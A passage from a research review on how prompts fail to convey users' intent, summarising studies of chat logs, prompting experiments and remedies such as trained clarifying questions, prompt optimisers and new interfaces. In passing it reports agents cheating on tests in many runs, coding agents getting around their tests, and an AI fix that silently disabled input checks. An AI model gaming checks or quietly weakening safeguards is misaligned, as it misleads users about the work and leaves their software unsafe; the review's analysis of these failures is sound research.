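The paper's summary states that language models were sixteen times less likely than humans to make follow-up requests. Those humans were the chatbots' users, who would naturally make more requests than an assistant. In the conversations between people, which are a better baseline, users made 1.7 times as many follow-up requests as assistants, so the imbalance with chatbots was about nine times as large.

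Human assistants asked clarifying questions in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the chatbots, but people had to correct chatbots or repeat themselves more than three times as often as with human assistants. The comparison therefore doesn't show that chatbots ask too few questions by human standards, though the human assistants may have had less need to ask because they handled a narrower range of tasks. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that differences between the data sets make direct comparisons difficult.

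Small differences in the table may also reflect labelling errors. The team checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against human labels for 108 messages, only seven of which were clarifications. Even the human annotators often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

The corrections probably don't include every case in which a user left out something they wanted. In the paper's example of a follow-up, a user receives a story and asks for a longer one. The researchers count this as progress, but the user may have wanted a long story from the start and failed to say so.

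Some users gave up on a conversation and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Problems also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of first user messages showed a problem of this kind, but the chance rose to 30% when the previous message had shown one. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. An early misunderstanding may have derailed these conversations, as in the simulated ones described earlier, but some requests are also harder than others and would cause trouble at every step.

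To test other models, Shaikh's team selected 1,740 opening messages from WildChat according to what the user did next. If the user had gone on to correct or clarify something, for example, a model passed only if it asked a clarifying question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the kind of question the test required in only about 2% of the cases that called for one. They correctly refrained from asking in 96% of the others. Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. In one message, the user asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, and it isn't obvious what a model should ask.

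Evidence on newer models comes from test sets rather than logs. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models still rarely ask clarifying questions by default. But *LHAW* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when given a tool for questioning a simulated user, varied how often it asked. It asked 0.99 questions per task when the missing information was critical and the user played a supervisor, and 0.22 when the omission was harmless and the user played an executive.

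### When people start with a complete question

Researchers can't tell from logs exactly what the user had in mind. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem by setting the task themselves. They recruited 650 paid online workers to answer multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics or moral judgements, with a bonus of ten cents for each right answer. For nine of their questions, participants had to use a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but they could write whatever they liked to it. The researchers also put the same questions directly to the models, 50 times each.

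The 34% figure mentioned earlier comes from this study. Chang and colleagues found that in 34% of conversations, the participant's first real message restated the question almost exactly, the model answered, and the participant submitted that answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* presents the figure as the share of cases in which people conveyed the whole instruction. That share could be well above 34%, because the other 66% include people who conveyed the whole question and then rejected the model's answer.

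Better evidence about omissions comes from questions that a model always answered correctly on its own but that participants using the model got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of these failures, the model never gave the participant a right answer to accept or reject.

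In 69% of the same conversations, the participant's first message did not closely restate the question. Many participants asked a related question instead, sometimes a maths problem with critical information missing. Rewording a question may often be harmless, so the 69% would be more informative alongside the figure for successful conversations.

Participants also corrected some of the models' mistakes. GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone, but nine points higher when people used them, and five if the participants had first tried to answer without help. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because there were more mistakes for them to catch.

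### Intent that forms during use

*ChatBench* gave its participants complete, prewritten questions. Most experiments on missing requirements also assume that users already know everything they want. But many people start with only a rough idea and decide what they want after seeing what the model produces.

In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) watched 24 people, mostly students, use Marble, a commercial tool that turns a text description into a 3D scene users can move through. Participants could create any world they liked and revise it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop. They thought aloud throughout, beginning with a description of the world they had in mind.

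Participants easily described themes and moods, such as a lobby at Christmas with a family laughing, or a robot praying to Buddha. They found layout and scale much harder to put into words, and mostly left them out. When they revised a prompt, they tended to add details such as a festival, beach chairs or night-time, without saying where anything should go. Pyae concludes that people develop their intent through the results they see.

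The added details alone don't prove this, because a participant may have wanted a night scene from the start and forgotten to mention it. *When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a study of pairs writing prompts together, has clearer cases. Eighteen students worked in pairs for two hours to design stage sets based on a Dylan Thomas poem, using the image generator Midjourney and, if they wished, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. The researchers then interviewed the students separately.

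One pair started with the words "sombrous" and "sad" and talked until they had more concrete ones, such as "dark room" and "whisper". Later, Midjourney drew a broken moon that neither had requested. They liked it and included the picture in their final selection. They hadn't thought of a broken moon before, so leaving it out of the prompt wasn't a mistake. If the model had asked what kind of moon they wanted, they might well have said a round one.

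The same pair disagreed about another set of images. One student thought their mood didn't suit the poem, but changed her mind after hearing her partner's interpretation. She said she would probably have rejected the images if she had been working alone. In the notation used earlier, the set A of acceptable outputs changed while the output y stayed the same.

People in these studies also started with some requirements they didn't want to change. The same two students wanted a young man standing beside his elderly father, but Midjourney kept drawing the son as a child. Another pair typed "Rock", meaning rock and roll, and got a stone. They tried "Rock music", got guitars and gave up. Either student would have understood "rock" from their conversation, but Midjourney received only the word. In Pyae's study, one participant asked for a single table and three people on a sofa, and Marble didn't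 reliably produce those numbers.

An experiment that scores every output against the original request can measure failures like these, but it would also count the broken moon as a failure. How much this matters depends on the task, since a stage designer may welcome a surprise but someone booking a flight probably wouldn't. One of Han's participants said he wouldn't use AI if it gave him only what he had specified.

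The tools also limited how far participants could develop an idea. Marble took between 8 and 16 minutes to build a world, and sometimes more than 30, and each attempt used credits. Because of the wait or the cost, participants often stopped while they still had changes in mind. Pyae allowed only text prompts, although Marble accepts other kinds of input, so some of the difficulty with layout came from the study's rules. The study by Han and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, and network problems sometimes forced the students to dictate their prompts to a researcher.

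### Prompting in the dark

In an often-cited 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and co-authors, people without expertise in AI often relied on trial and error and didn't work out systematically why an interaction had failed, according to the summary in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*. Han and colleagues connect that study with their own finding that people expect a model to understand them as another person would.

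Experience with software doesn't remove the problem. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do and leaves an AI agent to write it. The researchers surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them professional software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own tools. In the survey, 82.8% said they often split a complex task into smaller prompts. Yet 88.8% said they at least occasionally "prompted in the dark", varying the wording without knowing what helped, and 26.7% said they did so frequently.

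Pyae's participants had the same trouble. One added details to a prompt and saw no change in the new world. Others couldn't predict what a small edit would do, so they rewrote the whole prompt. Marble filled in so much that they had little chance to learn which words had which effects.

In the survey, 99.1% of developers had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure is weak evidence of how often it happens, since one bug in a career is enough to count. The examples are more informative. One developer received a fix that silently disabled the program's checks on user input, which a quick demonstration of the program wouldn't have revealed. This is misalignment in the narrow sense, because nobody who asks for a fix wants to lose those checks.

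Only 25.0% of the respondents in Latif and colleagues' study said that they read every line of generated code before running it. Those who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, with a correlation of −0.53. Both measures are self-reported, and the correlation may reflect how careful people are in general. Latif and colleagues treat such correlations as exploratory.

In the observed sessions, developers coped by moving their plans from the chat into files that the agent read. Several installed packages by hand, and one explained that Claude sometimes chose versions that were out of date or didn't exist. The same developer accepted code despite doubts about it, because discarding it would have wasted tokens already paid for. Users don't always want the output they keep, so a company that counts accepted suggestions would overestimate its model's success.

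Halfway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain or change part of the new application. Three couldn't find the relevant code. Two others had typed almost none of their code but went straight to the right place. Their teams' standing instructions had made the agent use a familiar structure, so these two could predict where things would be without knowing every line in advance.

Some surprises come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or provider that users can't see and that takes priority over what they write. In July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within a week. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that users may blame the model for a change in behaviour caused by such an edit. Their survey of 109 users found strong demand for more openness about system prompts,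 but it didn't measure how often edits change the answers people receive.

### What students report about their prompts

The 2026 survey of Chinese students asked directly about difficulties, but only 30 of the 234 respondents left a substantive comment. The percentages given earlier are shares of those 30. Twelve students (40.0%) commented on the match between prompt and intent, and seven (23.3%) had trouble formulating prompts.

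The comments are still useful as descriptions. One student complained that the AI "still does not understand what I mean", even after a very detailed description. This may be misalignment, or the description may have lacked the details the model needed. Another had difficulty defining specialised problems precisely, which is underspecification. A third found that the AI became confused and its output got worse after repeated requests for revisions, much as models did in the simulated conversations. Nobody can check any of these explanations without the prompts and the answers.

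Between 66% and 72% of students agreed with each of five positive statements about their prompting skill, and 69.2% said they preferred to specify all the details at the start. These answers are hard to reconcile with logs in which at least 23% of queries lack something important, though both could be accurate because the logs are older and come from other people. The survey recorded preferences rather than behaviour, and people can leave out a detail without realising that the model needs it.

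### How use compares with the laboratory

Studies of use and laboratory experiments both find all three problems, but they rarely measure the same thing.

| Problem | In use | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 23% of queries lack something important; more than 75% under a broader definition | Leaving out a requirement lowers the rate at which outputs meet it by 22.6% on average |
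| Misalignment | 23% of user messages correct a chatbot or restate a request, though some of those requests were unclear | Agents cheat in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |
| Unpredictability | 88.8% of surveyed developers at least occasionally can't tell which wording helps | The gap between good and bad runs grows from 24 to 50 points when a request arrives in pieces |

For underspecification, logs give an estimate of how often people leave things out, and experiments measure how much harm this does. The two kinds of evidence are harder to compare for misalignment. Testers design tasks that tempt an agent to cheat, so they may find more cheating than occurs in ordinary work. Logs of users' corrections may miss failures, because users can correct only the ones they notice.

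The evidence is mixed on how well users can rescue a conversation. When Chang's team had GPT-4o play the participants in their study, it greatly overestimated how well real people would do, because it didn't make their mistakes. Training the simulated user on real conversations made the estimates more accurate. The overestimate supports the view in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that its simulation probably understates the problem. However, real users might do better than the simulated users in that paper because they can object to a wrong assumption.

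Experiments and observational studies also differ in how they treat variation in output. In tests that repeat a prompt, researchers count a lower score in some runs as unreliability, but Han's students wanted pictures they couldn't have foreseen. They were frustrated when they had a definite idea and couldn't find the words to produce it. The 88.8% shows that developers often feel unable to tell which wording will work. It doesn't measure how often their guesses would be wrong, because nobody in these studies was asked to predict an output before seeing it.

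## Trials of remedies

When a prompt leaves out a requirement, the user could often supply it if asked, but it is hard to choose which questions to ask. A request for a picture of a family having breakfast leaves open the food, the table, the light and thousands of other details, and few people would answer more than a handful of questions to get one picture.

### What a question is worth

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much its answer should improve the result. Let h be the conversation so far, a the question, o the user's answer and U(y) how good the output y is for the user. The value of asking is then

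V(a|h) = E over o [ max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

where E is an average over everything the model doesn't know. The first term is the quality the model can expect if it asks, hears the answer and then makes the best picture it can. The second is the quality it can expect if it starts drawing straight away.

Their example is a breakfast picture for a furniture catalogue. To add some numbers, suppose getting the table right is worth 8 points to the user and getting the food right is worth 2. The table is equally likely to be oak or glass, and the food is equally likely to be pancakes or porridge. If the model guesses both, the expected score is 4 + 1 = 5 points. Asking about the table raises it to 8 + 1 = 9, a gain of 4 points. Asking about the food instead raises it to 4 + 2 = 6, a gain of only 1.

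Now suppose that nine out of ten such users want oak. Guessing oak gives an expected 7.2 + 1 = 8.2 points. Asking about the table adds only 0.8 to that, so the food question becomes the better one. When the details are independent, as they are here, a question's value is the importance of the detail multiplied by the chance that the model would guess it wrong. So an important detail may not be worth asking about if the model's default guess is usually right.

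By this formula, a question never has a negative value, because the model could always ignore the answer. The user's time has to be subtracted separately. If the time spent answering a question is worth 0.9 points to the user, the food question is still worth asking, but the table question isn't.

### Training a model to ask

A model can't calculate these values directly, because it has no access to what the user wants. M R and colleagues therefore trained one on requests where they knew exactly what was missing. They split descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user held the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. Finally, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model counted the hidden details in it.

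The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. It attempted each training request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more details than the average for that request. Most attempts recover the details that are easy to guess, so an attempt earns little extra reward for them, and the reward mostly goes to useful questions.

The table shows the share of hidden details recovered for 78 new pictures when the simulated user answered every question. "Impatient" simulated users could stop answering at any point during training.

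| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Training hardly changed how well the model guessed, so nearly all of the gain came from better questions. M R and colleagues had expected that training with impatient users would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first, but it didn't seem to. When the test users were also impatient, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details and the other trained version 69.1%. When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

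The team then recruited 76 people online to test the assistant trained with patient users. Each person saw six target pictures, wrote a prompt for each, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant asked the questions for half the pictures and the untrained one for the other half.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
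| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the target | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words. The trained assistant also used less than half as many tokens, because it did less internal reasoning before each question. When people answered one question or none, the two assistants did about equally well, which again suggests that the difference in performance came from the questions.

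The similarity gains roughly doubled, but they are small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Nobody asked participants whether they preferred the resulting pictures, and a viewer might not notice the improvement. The baseline was an untrained copy of the same small model, which had to keep asking questions until the user stopped it. A stronger model might ask good questions without this training.

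Participants could look at the target picture throughout, and their first prompts were long, with a median of 74 words. The trial therefore shows that good questions help people who know exactly what they want but have overlooked some of it. Someone who hasn't decided what the breakfast should look like would be harder to help.

A model can also answer first and state what it assumed. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, imagine someone who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. If the model says that its answer is the flight time from Italy to France, the user will see what to add. When the model guesses correctly, the user has nothing more to do. This approach works better for questions like this one, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, than for an agent about to buy a ticket.

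### Choosing what a prompt should state

Developers can look for missing requirements before release, but stating them all makes a prompt long, and models follow long lists less reliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* presents two prompt-rewriting programs designed with this problem in mind. Both judge a candidate prompt by how well its outputs meet every requirement on the developer's list, including any the prompt doesn't state.

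One program, COPRO-R, rewrites the prompt. It tends to group related requirements and put them in a more logical order, and it sometimes drops a few. The other, a Bayesian optimiser, only selects which requirements to state. A list of 19 requirements allows more than 500,000 combinations, so the optimiser tries a few and uses the results to choose what to try next.

The team used Llama 3.3 70B to test both on 60 prompts that each stated 19 of 20 requirements. The table shows how often outputs met the requirements.

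| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's general optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Rewritten by COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Shortened by the Bayesian optimiser | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The two new programs improved on the original prompts by 4.8 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for travel advice. The team reports that the Bayesian optimiser also cut the number of tokens by 43%, and by about half for product descriptions. OpenAI's optimiser made the prompts two to four times as long and improved them very little.

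The original prompts already stated 19 of the 20 requirements, so most of the failures that the programs fixed were failures to follow a stated requirement. The trial is therefore better evidence of a remedy for misalignment than for underspecification, although the team designed the programs with omitted requirements in mind. The Bayesian optimiser dropped 77% of the format requirements but 53% of all requirements, which fits the earlier finding that models usually handle format well by default.

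Somebody still has to list the requirements and build an automatic check for each one. That may be worthwhile for a product that runs the same prompt repeatedly, but not for writing a single letter. A shortened prompt also depends more on the model's defaults, which can change when the provider updates the model. The team therefore recommends that developers keep testing the requirements they have left out of the prompt.

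### Guidelines for people who write prompts

Most users don't have a list of 20 requirements. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes AGOPS, a system meant to produce a checklist of what people tend to forget in a particular kind of task. For short Python functions, its advice included listing the parameters in order, stating whether the function changes its input, and adding one to three examples that settle tricky cases.

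AGOPS starts with incomplete questions whose correct answers are known. One model, playing the user, reads the incomplete question, the correct answer and a draft guideline, then writes a fuller prompt. A second model tries to answer from this prompt alone. The system scores the answers, revises the guideline and repeats the process.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on four sets of questions.

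| Questions | Incomplete original | Rewritten without a guideline | Rewritten with the AGOPS guideline | Complete original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from a general knowledge test | 24.8% | 54.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| School maths problems | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Medical questions | 87.7% | 74.9% | 90.4% | 98.6% |
| Short programming tasks | 33.9% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% |

Richter and colleagues summarise the benefit as 15.5% to 81.7% "on average", but those figures are the gains on the medical questions and the school maths problems respectively, in percentage points, over prompts that the first model wrote without a guideline. The average gain over all four sets is about 42 points. For Qwen3 32B, the gains ranged from about 10 to 71 points. Rewriting without a guideline had made the medical questions worse, so the guided version was only 2.7 points better than the incomplete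 original.

The main weakness is that the model playing the user had seen the correct answer, and no real users took part. AGOPS rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer's text, but a paraphrase could pass. On the programming tasks, the guided prompts even outperformed the complete original descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the originals and found no sign of leaked answers when they inspected the guidelines, but some information from the correct programs may still have reached the prompts. The results are best read as an estimate of how much a guideline could help someone who knows every relevant fact and follows the advice perfectly.

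The same experiments show the limits of improving a prompt without new information from the user. GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer 94.6% of the incomplete school maths problems. After a standard prompt optimiser revised its instructions, it declined only 15.8%, but it mostly gave wrong answers instead, and its accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

Developers can instead give these guidelines to the model as a list of things to ask about. After ten turns of conversation, this raised scores by about 33 points on the programming tasks and 14 on the school maths problems. Users then have to answer the model's questions, but they don't need to read the guidelines.

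### One template for every task

The 5W3H template is general and needs no training examples. It has eight entries: what the user wants, why, for whom, when, where, how to do it, how much of it and how it should feel. On the commercial platform where people use the template, the user writes a one-line request, a model drafts the other seven entries from it, and the user can correct the draft.

*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* compares short prompts with prompts based on the 5W3H template on 60 tasks with three Chinese models. A separate run of DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models, rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it served the user's likely goal.

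| Task | Short prompt | Template, written as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.82 | 4.50 |
| Technical explanation | 4.42 | 4.78 |
| Travel | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| All tasks | 4.34 | 4.61 |

The template helped most when a short request could mean many things. "Analyse the online education market" might call for a page of background or a long report for investors. A request for a Tokyo itinerary is easier to interpret, and the template's extra details gave the model more to get wrong. Supplying the template as raw data instead of ordinary sentences lowered the overall score to 4.09, below that of the short prompts.

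The short prompts scored higher on all five conventional measures, which included structure and overall quality. Their score for obeying constraints is meaningless, because they contained no constraints and got full marks anyway, but the other four results are harder to dismiss. The experiment also had no separate record of intent, so the judge had to infer what the writer of a short prompt wanted. Some of the template's advantage may therefore come from giving the judge a clearer goal to look for.

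In a survey from the same study, 20 existing users of the platform recalled needing about 3.3 follow-up messages per task before they adopted the template and 1.1 afterwards. Memories from existing users are weak evidence, and the study's author works for the company behind the platform. A stronger test would record what users want before they write anything and then count their actual messages.

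### Repeating what the user has already said

None of these prompting methods deals with information that the user gives later in the conversation. The study that split requests such as Jay's snowball problem into pieces also tested two ways of repeating the pieces, on four of its tasks. In one, each new message restated everything the user had said so far. In the other, the conversation went on as usual until a final message recapped all the earlier ones.

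| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces, without repetition | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with each message restating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with one recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything recovered about 18% of GPT-4o's loss, and the final recap recovered about half. The recap is unrealistic as an automatic remedy because software would have to predict which message will be the last. A user may think a conversation is over and then remember another requirement. Restating everything each time avoids this problem but makes the conversation longer. With five pieces, the user's messages contain 15 pieces in total instead of five.

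Both methods leave the model's earlier wrong answers in the conversation, which may be why neither restored the original score. A user who notices that a long chat has gone wrong can copy all the requirements into a new one. This is close to the experiment's control condition, in which GPT-4o received all the pieces in one message and scored 90.9. Copying them takes some work, but the user decides when to do it, so there is no need to predict when the conversation will end.

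Repetition adds no requirements, so it is a remedy for misalignment rather than underspecification.

### Interfaces beyond the text box

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris has argued that prompting is a poor interface for generative AI and should be phased out. Several research groups have built alternatives or additions to prompting, but have tested them on few people.

For *IntentFlow*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 papers on such systems and found four kinds of help for users: putting wishes into words, discovering new ones, keeping track of them, and checking whether the output reflects them. They then built a writing tool that combines all four. The tool turns a user's ordinary request into a goal and a list of separate wishes, such as "keep the article short". It adds sliders and tags for qualities like length and focus, and links each wish to the passages it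 affected.

Twelve people each completed one writing task with this tool and one with an ordinary chat interface that used the same model, GPT-4o. The tasks were a social media post explaining a scientific idea and an email applying for a job as a personal secretary.

| Average number of actions per person | Chat | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a wish | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Correcting a misunderstood wish | 4.3 | 0.5 |
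| Adjusting a wish | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Deleting a wish | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Going back to an earlier version | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The first four rows add up to about ten actions with either interface, but with IntentFlow people spent their effort on refining the text instead of repeating themselves. When participants using chat went back to an earlier version, they followed this with another correction 59% of the time. One explained that asking for a change to one part had changed the whole text. Participants rated their workload about a fifth lower with IntentFlow, mostly because it took less effort and caused less frustration.

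Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Participants labelled their own chat messages, while the software labelled every slider movement as an adjustment. Someone who moved the length slider because the tool had ignored a request for a short text would count as adjusting what they wanted, but repeating the request in chat would probably count as a correction. The fall in returns to earlier versions is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on those labels. The study covered one session of two short tasks, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using the extra controls.

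*AI-Instruments*, by Riche and colleagues, offers image tools for users who can recognise what they want but can't describe it. A "container" produces several variations of a picture, for example in different drawing styles. A "brush" picks up the style of one picture and applies it to part of another. Twelve people from one large organisation tried the tools after using a chat prompt, and all saw advantages. One liked a brush because it could identify a style they couldn't put into words. Another said of the containers, "I don't have to think too much about what I want, which is helpful".

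Riche and colleagues collected participants' comments but didn't measure whether people got better pictures or worked faster. One participant found prompting quicker for getting exactly what they wanted, and another pointed out that people can prompt by voice alone, while these tools need a screen and a pointer. Several struggled to retrace their steps, which is easier in a chat because it records them in order.

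Pointing helps when words don't identify exactly which part of an image to change. An instruction to change "the upper-right flower petal" may be ambiguous to an image model, but a brush stroke over the petal shows which one the user means. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools turn a click, stroke or sketch into something the model can use, such as a mask that marks the chosen pixels, and attach it to the text prompt. The paper sorts existing tools into twelve recurring combinations of text and gesture. It is a guide for designers and doesn't measure how much any combination helps, but it is relevant to the trouble that Marble's users had with layout.

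Most of these tools give the user feedback after the model has produced something. Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, propose previews that appear before the user sends the prompt. When the user pauses while typing, the interface shows an outline of the likely answer and a small map of its length. The user can delete a topic from the outline or rewrite the prompt. In a document editor, a slider for formality could display sample phrases as it moves. An agent could mark the button it intends to click next so that the user could stop it.

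The preview is the only one of these designs aimed mainly at unpredictability, and nobody has tested it with users. It uses computing time whenever the user pauses, and it helps only if the final output follows it. An outline would reveal a missing topic but not a tone the user dislikes. Researchers could test previews by checking whether people predict the output better with one than without.

The evidence so far favors adding other controls alongside prompts over phasing prompts out. IntentFlow still begins with a typed request, and the tools that rely on pointing mostly combine it with text. People in the AI-Instruments study preferred different methods for different tasks. Morris may still be right that a blank text box is a poor starting point.

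### When a gap shouldn't be filled

The participants who described target pictures answered a median of three questions per picture, even though the study offered a bonus for good results. An assistant in ordinary use might get fewer answers. A question the user can't answer wastes one of the few the assistant can ask, like asking the person whose friend had stopped talking to them why it happened. In the breakfast example, the question about the table was worth 4 points. If only one user in four knows what the table should be made of, the question's average value falls to 1 point, and the other three users have spent time on a question that didn't help them.

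People also leave things out on purpose. Stoica and colleagues consider the freedom to make vague requests one of the main strengths of language models. Some users don't mind which option they get, and the formula handles these cases correctly. If a user would be equally happy with pancakes or porridge, there is no value in asking which to choose or in choosing one over the other. An assistant that asks anyway makes the user do work they had hoped to avoid.

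The formula works less well for someone who is exploring, because it assumes that the user's preferences exist before the question is asked. The students who designed stage sets liked the broken moon only once they saw it, so a question beforehand could have ruled it out. IntentFlow users, too, sometimes discovered a new wish while adjusting an earlier one. Several varied drafts would probably help these users more than a question.

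It is hard to tell from a prompt whether the user forgot a detail or left it for the model to choose. "Draw a moon" could be either. A practical rule is for the assistant to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. It can vary the moon freely, since the user can reject a picture in a second, but it should ask before it books a flight or deletes a file. Users can help by adding "surprise me" or "ask me before you start".

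Few of these remedies deal with a model that understands a clear request but doesn't follow it. Stoica and colleagues suggest that developers should describe how to check a result as well as what it should be. For a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent car for $1, they propose setting a minimum price and monitoring offers. They don't test this. Such a check would stop a $1 offer whatever caused the chatbot to make it, but a model under pressure to pass a check may find a way around it, as the coding agents did with their tests.

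The table compares the remedies across the three problems. A dash means that the remedy isn't aimed at that problem or that nobody has reported an effect on it.

| Remedy | Underspecification | Misalignment | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clarifying questions | Better results from fewer answers, when users know what they want | – | – |
| Stating assumptions | Shows the user what the model guessed; proposed, not tested | – | Explains a surprise afterwards |
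| Requirements-aware optimisers | Find requirements that can safely go unstated | Requirements met 4.8 points more often on average | Need retesting after model updates |
| AGOPS guidelines | Large gains with a simulated user who had seen the answers | – | – |
| 5W3H template | Helps with ambiguous business tasks, hurts with travel | – | – |
| Repeating earlier messages | – | Recovers part of the loss in long conversations | – |
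| IntentFlow | Helps users list and discover wishes | Fewer corrections among 12 users | Links each wish to the text it affected |
| AI-Instruments | Helps users who lack the words; comments only | Lets users fix one part of a picture | Shows several possible results |
| Text with pointing or sketching | Supplies places and shapes that are hard to describe; not measured | – | – |
| Previews before sending | Could reveal a missing topic; not tested | Could let users stop an agent's next step; not tested | The main aim; not tested |
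| Automatic checks on results | – | Could block outputs that break a rule; proposed, not tested | – |
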